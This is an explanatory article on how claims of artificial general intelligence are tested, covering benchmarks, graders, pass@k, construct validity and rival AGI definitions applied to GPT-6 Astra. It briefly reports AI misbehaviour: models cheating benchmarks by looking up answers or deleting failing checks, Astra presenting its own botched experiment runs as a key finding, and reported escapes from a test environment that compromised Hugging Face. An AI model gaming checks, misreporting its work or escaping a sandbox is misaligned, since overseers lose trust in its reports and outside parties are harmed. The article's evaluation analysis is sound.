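# Testing claims of artificial general intelligence: benchmarks, impressions and evaluation before release

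## What a capability claim says and how AI models are tested before release

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's, though people disagree about exactly what the term means. The argument today is mostly about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and that developers then train further to answer questions, write software and operate computers. Companies, academics and governments test these models all the time and still disagree about what the results mean. When the American developer OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the model's test results, concluded that it had not reached AGI.

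A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do some class of things at some level. Brockman's remark, taken at face value, is a capability claim. "This model can repair bugs in Python programs" is another, though much narrower and easier to check. To judge either claim, a reader has to know what happens in a test and what the claim leaves unspecified.

### Where the term comes from

Mark Gubrud and a later group of AI researchers came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" independently. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the danger of new arms races. He meant machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could reason with general knowledge and replace people in almost any industrial or military role. They did not have to be conscious. Hardly anyone noticed the phrase.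 Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and credits Gubrud with the earlier use, which the group learned of only some years later. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the term's success to frustration with a field that had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone who worked on those tasks.

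### How a test works

In a basic test, someone gives the model a task and applies a scoring rule to its response. For a multiple-choice chemistry question, that means comparing the letter the model chose with an answer key. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with its scoring rule, so that different people can give different models the same test and compare the results.

In many current tests, the model has to carry out a task rather than answer questions. It works as an agent, which means it gets a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes one step after another until it stops. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, the agent receives a bug report from a popular Python project and edits the project's code. A scoring program then runs the project's own tests, and the attempt counts only if the tests that failed before now pass and the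 others still pass.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines some useful terms. A trial is one attempt at a task. The transcript is the record of everything the model wrote and did, and the outcome is the state of things at the end. The two can disagree, as when an agent announces that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation. A grader will miss this failure if it reads only the announcement and doesn't check the database. Graders may be programs, other language models working from a written rubric, or people. Programs are quick and cheap but mark down correct answers that come in an unexpected form. Language models handle open-ended work better, but somebody has to check their marks against human ones. Human experts give the most trustworthy marks, but they are slow and expensive.

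A harness is the software around a model that controls what input the model receives, what information carries over between steps and which tools it can use. Anthropic calls this the agent harness and uses "evaluation harness" for the program that assigns tasks, records the trials and adds up the scores. A language model on its own only produces text, so any test of an agent also tests its harness.

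The same model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers run several trials and must choose how to count them. Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k trials, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k trials succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. For a model that succeeds three times in four, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. With ten trials, pass@10 is more than 99.99% and pass^10 is about 6%. A mathematician who can check every proposed proof may care only about pass@k, but an airline that puts an agent in front of customers needs it to work every time and would look at pass^k.

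A score also needs a baseline. Ten percent may be terrible or remarkable, depending on how people score on the same tasks. For this reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes advice on baselines such as human performance. These comparisons are often uneven. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions, practice rounds and attention checks, while the model gets only the question.

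### What a model did and what it can do

A capability claim is about what a model can do, and inferring that from what it did on a test can go wrong in both directions. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what someone shows on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with one student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails because of nerves. According to the paper, researchers who study language models look hard for the first kind of case but rarely for the second.

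Models sometimes cheat on benchmarks by looking up the answers online or removing the checks they are failing, but they also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that found tasks which asked for a script without saying where the scoring program would look for it. An agent could write a good script and score zero. On another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. When a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic's engineers first suspect that the task is faulty.

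Testers seldom specify which ability a score measures, which is the central complaint of *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025). *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) uses a set of mazes as an example. A tester can report the share of mazes that an agent solved, or try to estimate the underlying skill that explains why it solved some and not others. If the mazes are replaced with easier ones, the share rises, but the estimate of skill should stay the same. Most people want the estimate, but it depends on a theory of what makes a maze hard, and no agreed theory of this kind exists for "reasoning" or "research ability". *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) defines a capability more modestly, as a named behaviour that somebody can observe in a real application, measure, and find to differ between models. This definition is easier to apply but supports fewer conclusions about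 tasks that nobody has tried.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder still. A failure may mean that the ability is absent, or only that nobody found the prompt, tools or settings that would bring it out. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) includes distinguishing between these two cases among its open problems. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance. Testers cannot try every possible input, so a claim that a model cannot do something always depends on how hard they tried to elicit the ability.

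### The five parts of a capability claim

A complete capability claim specifies the system, the tasks, the test conditions, who the system is compared with, and the threshold it exceeds. Headlines tend to omit most of these details.

The system is the model together with its version, settings and harness. A model's name alone does not identify the system. The International Network warns that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one lets it process less text at a time.

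The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index that the research group Epoch AI uses to score models. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was lower than the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Test conditions include time, tools, the number of tries and any human help. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. In a separate safety comparison with rival models, OpenAI used a generic harness and left out protections that users of its products normally have. This made the comparison fairer, but the result describes the model in a test harness rather than the product people buy.

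A claim of "human level" performance should specify the humans used for comparison, who might be average adults, trained beginners, working professionals or the best people in the field. Scores on human exams are a poor measure of human-level ability. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that lawyers do, but Mitchell cautions in Scientific American that a machine with a similar score may not.

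The threshold covers how good the result must be and how often the model must achieve it. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra can work independently for 12 hours when the required success rate is 50%, but for only 70 minutes when it is 80%.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 and other models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, and marked the results against a checklist of what they expect from an employee. Their findings are enough to make the claim "Claude Fable 5.1 performs at human level" specific in two ways.

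| Part of the claim | A true version | A false version |
|---|---|---|
| System | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Tasks | Making a basic chart | Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research |
| Conditions | One try | No person correcting the work |
| Compared with | Epoch's employees | Epoch's employees |
| Threshold | Acceptable most of the time | Every item on the employee checklist |

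On the wider set of tasks, Fable 5.1 averaged 65% of the checklist, level with GPT-6 Astra, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had handed it in. The average excludes basic charts, which Hong and colleagues removed because the model had become good enough at them that Epoch now partly automates that step. The model's ability with charts still has limits. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one, while a human designer drew a clean and simple one. If the threshold were lowered to half the checklist, the false version of the claim would be true, at least on average. Newer models still fall short of the full threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of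 Epoch's index.

### Level and trajectory

A capability claim is about what a system can do at a given date, whereas a trajectory claim is about how fast AI capability is changing or where it will be by some date. People often answer one kind of claim with the other.

AI agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index are low but rising quickly. The index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields from architecture to video, and human judges compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional. The main result in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Decoder reported that the best agent's share had risen from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months.

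A level claim needs one sound measurement, while a trajectory claim needs at least two comparable ones and, if it extends into the future, a reason to expect the trend to continue. Hong and colleagues warn that Epoch's 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since the items the models already satisfy may be the easy ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions, but when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about those models.

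Fast gains can also mislead people about future progress. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to above 80% in a single year, but they can't rise by another 40 points because the scale ends at 100%. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, distinguished between what AI can do now and what it may do later when he tried to get it to do his own job. It failed every task, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

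### Evaluation before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a finished or nearly finished model before its developer releases it. The developer does much of this testing, and outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, do some of the rest. The developer publishes results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. OpenAI describes internal and external testing of GPT-6 Astra, including automated attacks by its own testing systems.

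Governments also test models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, works with leading American developers to evaluate their models. The International Network has linked such bodies from nine countries and the European Union since November 2024. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. NIST has since started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the launch came after reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

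Developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. A developer's own safety policy may require extra safeguards once a model passes a set level of ability. Buyers use published results to choose between systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations that others can reproduce and whose results hold outside the test conditions.

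Testers have little time because the final version of a model is available only between the end of training and the launch, and each week of testing delays the product. Careful testing is also slow. The International Network advises testers to start with small trial runs, adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and take the final score on another, repeat each task, read transcripts for odd behaviour, and check any automatic grader against human judges. At 40 minutes a task, running a hundred tasks five times each takes more than 300 hours. Computers can run those trials in parallel, but people still have to read the transcripts.

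Outside evaluators have limited access because the developer controls the model and chooses which version, settings and records to share. Safeguards make it harder to test what a model can do, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out. To measure that ability, testers need a version without the refusals or enough time to find a way around them. Outside evaluators are also often short of resources, and the International Network does not specify which steps they should keep when they cannot do them all.

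## Competing definitions of general intelligence and the verdicts they give

More time and better access would make the tests of GPT-6 Astra more reliable, but they would not settle whether it is AGI, because the people arguing about it define AGI differently. A model that meets one definition may fall well short of another.

### The announcements of September 2026

Greg Brockman hedged his claim about AGI. At the press briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September, he said that people might one day look back and decide that AGI arrived around this time, perhaps with this model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement,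 saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably cross "most people's AGI threshold".

Three days after OpenAI launched Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated the company. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI trained the model on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang gave no definition of AGI to check his claim against, though his financial interest doesn't make it false. He had also declared AGI before, as TechSpot (2026) noted. OpenAI's official account avoided the term and listed benchmark scores. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

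Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test that Astra had passed. Researchers have proposed several definitions that could fill the gap.

### Levels of performance and breadth

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid of breadth and performance. Breadth is either narrow or general, and performance runs from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman. Each performance level corresponds to a percentile of human ability. For example, a competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, because people may choose to use even a very capable system as just a tool.

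*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reviews this definition and its rivals. The Google DeepMind researchers rated the language models of the time as emerging AGI. They thought competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by the term, and no public system had reached it. However, they described what a suitable set of tests would have to cover without supplying one, so two careful people can put the same model on different levels.

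Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks breadth is enough for a system to count as AGI. He considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word of any text, he argues, and people can then ask it for an open-ended range of things. By this standard Astra is AGI, but Brockman's announcement was not news, because much weaker models had met the standard several years earlier.

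### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from the results of mental tests, and adapts those tests for machines. Ten components each count for 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. The models did well on the components that rely most on knowledge and very badly at storing new long-term memories.

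An average can hide a failure of this kind. A model with perfect marks on nine components and zero on memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, although a person who could never form a new memory would struggle to hold a job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes this objection and argues that a severe deficit in one ability should pull down the whole score. One way is to use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. If the model got 10% for memory storage and full marks elsewhere, its ordinary average would be 91% but its geometric mean would be 79%, and if it got zero for memory storage, its geometric mean would be zero.

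Testers also have to decide what counts as memory. Today's agents rely on notes that they write to a file and reread later. Brockman told Stratechery that, as long as a system can learn and adapt to its user, it is a detail whether it remembers through such notes or through changes to the model itself. Testers who agree will give Astra credit for its notes, while those who want to measure the model alone will remove them and may then find the same memory deficit that counted against GPT-5.

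### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Suppose two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand. They would score equally on a performance test, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

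The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. In 2025 the best competition entry on the second version got 24% of the hidden puzzles right. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, an agent enters an unfamiliar environment with no instructions and has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark covers only a specific part of general intelligence. He expects there will never be a single test for all of it.

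How efficient Astra looks also depends on whether the measure includes training. ARC Prize compares the number of actions that people and models take inside the game, and by that measure Astra does very well. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI early, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first. If training is included, Astra is far less efficient than any person.

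### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Testing this would require comparing AI with workers in many occupations, taking into account quality, cost and supervision. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, or whether AI must already be doing the work rather than just be capable of it.

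Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI progress has made both dates look late, but the 69-year gap between answers to two such similar questions still shows how much the wording affects the answer.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to defining general intelligence by economic value. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A firm may also replace a worker with a system that is worse but cheaper. At the launch, Brockman used OpenAI's second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This avoids the problem of economic value, but Johnson pointed out that it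 doesn't specify which humans the systems must be smarter than, at what, or with which tools.

### Doing without the term

If every definition has problems like these, researchers could stop asking whether a model is intelligent and instead measure how widely and reliably it works, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend in *On the Measure of a Model*. They found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI puzzles did not necessarily do better in human preference ratings or on practical tasks such as extracting information from text.

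Dhar and colleagues replace intelligence with generality, which they calculate from ψ(h), a model's average success on tasks of difficulty h. Two models may have the same overall average even though one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other sometimes fails on trivial ones. To tell them apart, the researchers calculate S, the spread of the curve ψ(h) around its centre, and define generality as 1/S. A model that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a small spread for its level of ability, and users can predict where it will fail.

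Under this formula, S² equals H³/12 for a model that succeeds at every task up to difficulty H and fails at every harder one. A model that can handle tasks twice as difficult, with an equally clean cut-off, therefore gets a generality score almost two-thirds lower. The score is useful only alongside a separate measure of the difficulty of tasks the model can solve. Somebody also has to choose the range of tasks, and deciding which tasks matter raises much the same disagreement as deciding what AGI means.

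### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something that its designers cannot explain. Other proposals involve making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree or doing the jobs that people do for pay. The paper also covers Atari games, robotics, self-driving cars, recent benchmarks and the ten tasks that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AGI claims, proposed with Miles Brundage.

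The Society found no generally accepted test of AGI, and Astra has no result on many of the proposed tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models instead. Astra's available scores range from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench.

The AGI Society also cautions against crediting Astra with another model's work. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. Outside mathematicians still had to examine it. Whatever they conclude, only the formalization and verification are evidence about Astra. The proof itself is relevant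 to Brockman's belief that OpenAI had reached AGI, because that concerns the company's unreleased models too, but it does not support Huang's claim, which credited Astra.

| Definition | What would qualify a system | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone | Handles an open-ended range of requests | Works across mathematics, software, science and office tasks | AGI, like much weaker models before it |
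| Levels of AGI | Competent level across a wide range of tasks | High but uneven benchmark scores, no agreed set of tests | Depends on who rates it |
| Cognitive profile | Matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57%, and Astra's result depends on whether notes count as memory | Not shown |
| Learning efficiency | Learns unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people | Near-perfect on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness | Strong evidence, but from one type of task |
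| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees | Not met on present evidence |
| No use of the term | Nothing | Any result counts only for the task tested | None |

The verdict under the levels definition is the most open to argument. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business consultancy Forrester, puts Astra just inside the competent level. It accuses independent critics of moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. Its example is Marcus, who helped to develop the cognitive-profile definition but answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which go beyond what Forrester would require of AGI. The charter's definition is the hardest for Astra to satisfy, because much paid work is physical and a model that works through a computer would have to outperform people at nearly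 all the rest to reach "most".

### A method for judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones designed the DAF-AGI framework to compare definitions by how well they could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. Each definition is rated low, partial or high on five questions. Can people turn it into a test whose result they would agree on? Does it fix a broad range of abilities in advance, or require success in unfamiliar conditions? Does it state whether the system must act autonomously? Does it specify the people or standard for comparison? Does the rule stay the same once results are in? There is no total score, because a total would hide the differences.

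The cognitive profile and learning efficiency definitions score highest, with three high marks and two partial ones each. "Levels of AGI" gets high marks for breadth and autonomy and partial ones for the rest, and OpenAI's charter gets five partial marks. A common informal definition of AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, scores lowest. It gets a partial mark on the first question and low marks on the rest, because whoever makes the claim can choose both the tasks and the people for comparison.

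Aguilera Briones then tests against all of these definitions the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can hold only under the informal definition, and only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. It fails under the cognitive profile because of the gaps in memory, and under learning efficiency because of the 24% on ARC puzzles. Google DeepMind's researchers assigned only the level "emerging". Under the charter, there is no verdict without evidence that AI can replace workers on a large scale, and those who reject the term decline to answer. The claim sounds stronger than it is because it uses the cognitive profile's comparison with a well-educated adult but drops the requirement to match that adult in every ability.

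The framework also records who wrote each definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rules. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows why this matters. According to Aguilera Briones, public accounts indicate that under the 2019 terms, OpenAI itself initially decided whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, on which some of Microsoft's exclusive rights depended. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and the remaining payments independent of technological milestones.

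Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. The claim under test and the informal definition under which it passes are both reconstructions that no actual proponent worded. A proponent who had defined general intelligence more carefully might have done better. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since removed much of the reason for failing the claim under learning efficiency, but the objection about memory would need a new test.

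### The dispute over human-level intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature seven months before Astra, that AGI was already here. They start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their central argument about evidence: we infer that other people understand from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.

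Chen and colleagues also object to standards that no person could meet. Individual people make mistakes and know little outside their own fields, yet nobody denies that they have general intelligence. Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California describes the paper's three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in a separate study people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues find that leading models meet the first two and that hardly any human meets the third.

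In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse their opponents of confusing good test performance with intelligence. They maintain that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people later weakened it to mean benchmark scores or economic usefulness. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already included replacing people in their jobs.

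Their better argument is that the same behaviour can have different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, the people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. A test that scored only the final ratings would miss this weakness. But overconfidence is also behaviour, and a better test can measure it, so the experiment is a stronger argument against crude benchmarks than against judging intelligence by behaviour.

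Part of the reply may become outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI proofs of open mathematical problems because models had mostly recombined known techniques, sometimes on problems that few people had worked on. Many people have worked on the famous Navier–Stokes problem, so if OpenAI's proposed proof is correct, it can't be discounted for lack of earlier attempts.

Philosophers who discussed the paper raised other objections. Daniel Story, in the comments on Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but call it an anthropocentric bias when critics ask for a body and motor skills. They could reply that moving about is not a cognitive task, but then their argument would depend heavily on which tasks count as cognitive. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were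 the same. Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, went further with an old thought experiment. A large enough table of stored answers could respond correctly to anything a person typed, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin argued that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people because we know they produce it in roughly the way we do.

Both papers accept that language models do not form independent goals. Chen and colleagues compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues count goal-directed behaviour among the original requirements for AGI. Chen and colleagues also grant that models need far more data than children do, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet's definition rules out that reply. More testing would not resolve either disagreement,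 because both are about what general intelligence requires.

### Whether the disagreement will last

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described some concepts in politics, art and religion as essentially contested. Competent people keep disagreeing about how to apply such a concept, "democracy" for example, even when they agree on the facts, because people use the word to evaluate a thing as well as to describe it. Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" shares several features of these concepts, though perhaps not all, and concludes that better evidence about AI systems will not be enough to end the dispute over AGI.

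Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a simpler explanation: any vague destination looks vaguer as one gets close to it. Passengers on their way to "the mountains" all agree 200 miles away that they have not arrived. In the foothills they may start to argue, although nobody has changed their mind about what a mountain is, and at the summit they agree again. Similarly, a chess program from the 1990s fell short of AGI under every definition above. Astra satisfies some of them and not others, so differences between the definitions that once did not affect the verdict now lead to opposite ones.

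If Irving is right, people should agree again once systems meet even the strictest definition. But if AGI is essentially contested, some people will go on disagreeing however capable the systems become.

Irving's explanation fits Brockman's experience. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had expected a moment everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but by the launch he was calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler records in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The explanation also fits the change in the evidence on learning efficiency between the 2025 competition and Astra, which came from better models and did not require anyone to revise Chollet's definition. Most of the definitions compare AI with people, so a system that reliably did everything a well-educated adult can do, including remembering, learning and holding down a job, would satisfy nearly all of them.

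It would not satisfy Maudlin, who would still want to know how the system produced its answers. It also would not answer Rebecca Johnson's question about why economic value should set the standard. Chen and colleagues object to a different kind of resistance from some critics, which they describe as "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what AI has achieved (quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, 2026). A critic can avoid that complaint by stating in advance which result would count as AGI. If Brockman or Huang had done the same, their announcements could have been checked.

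## What a benchmark score shows about an ability and about real work

Suppose Brockman had announced in advance that a score of 90% on a benchmark would count as AGI. Anyone could then have checked whether GPT-6 Astra reached 90%. They would still have had to decide whether the benchmark measures general intelligence, and whether a model with that score can do what people use their intelligence for, such as holding down a job. Psychologists have faced the same difficulty for much longer. They can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they infer them from answers to test questions and have to justify the inference. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

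### Evidence that a test measures an ability

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Some tests are easy to validate because their scores can be compared with an outcome. An air force that selects pilots with a written test can later check who learned to fly. No single outcome shows whether a questionnaire measures anxiety, so Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing the questionnaire together with a theory of anxiety. If the theory predicts that people become more anxious before surgery and calmer after taking a certain drug, their scores should rise and fall accordingly. Each successful prediction supports both the questionnaire and the theory. A failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. Cronbach and Meehl called the full set of predicted relations a nomological network.

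Researchers have not agreed on a theory of this kind for the abilities of language models, but testers can still collect the evidence it would require. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several types of this evidence.

Content evidence shows whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. The AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark built from these questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Good coverage also depends on the claim being tested. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 work tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. They left out government and real estate because they want to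 track the fields where the best models will matter most. GDPx may do that well, but even a perfect score would not show that a model meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers most economically valuable work.

Criterion evidence compares scores with an outcome that matters outside the test. For a programming benchmark, one such outcome is whether a real project's maintainers would accept the code. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a summary of research by METR, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. The benchmark still separates better models from worse ones, because code that fails the tests is useless, but its scores overstate how often a model writes code that a project would use.

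Testers can also compare benchmarks with one another. Convergent evidence means that different tests of the same ability give similar results, and discriminant evidence means that tests of different abilities give different results. If every benchmark ranked models in the same order, a mathematics benchmark might not be measuring anything specific to mathematics. Lee's breakdown of scores by subject is modest discriminant evidence, because GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. The overall index, on which Astra led 166 to 164, does not show that difference.

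### From test items to a job

People who cite a benchmark score to show what a model can do at work make two inferences. They infer from the model's correct answers to certain items that it has an ability, and from that ability that it can do a job.

The first inference is uncertain because many descriptions of the ability fit the same answers. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates this with a riddle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. "Grue" means green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Until that date, every observation that supports "all emeralds are green" also supports "all emeralds are grue", but the second statement predicts that emeralds first examined later will be blue. Similarly, a model's correct answers on a law test may show general legal reasoning, or only skill at answering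 questions about a supplied text, or familiarity with a common style of question. Each description predicts the same answers on the test, but they predict different results when a lawyer asks for a memo on current law, with sources. Adding more questions of the same style doesn't help, because every description predicts success on those too. Testers have to change the feature they suspect, for example by withholding the text, and see whether the model still succeeds.

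Wrong answers are also ambiguous. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require output in a fixed format, such as a data file with named fields. A model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong loses marks for something the benchmark isn't meant to measure. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately or letting the model try again.

The second inference adds more steps. A firm uses an application built on a model rather than the model alone, its staff check the output, and the consequences depend on what the firm does with the work. Reynolds gives the example of legal-research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) on the grounds that the tools looked up real documents. When outside researchers tested such tools, they found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

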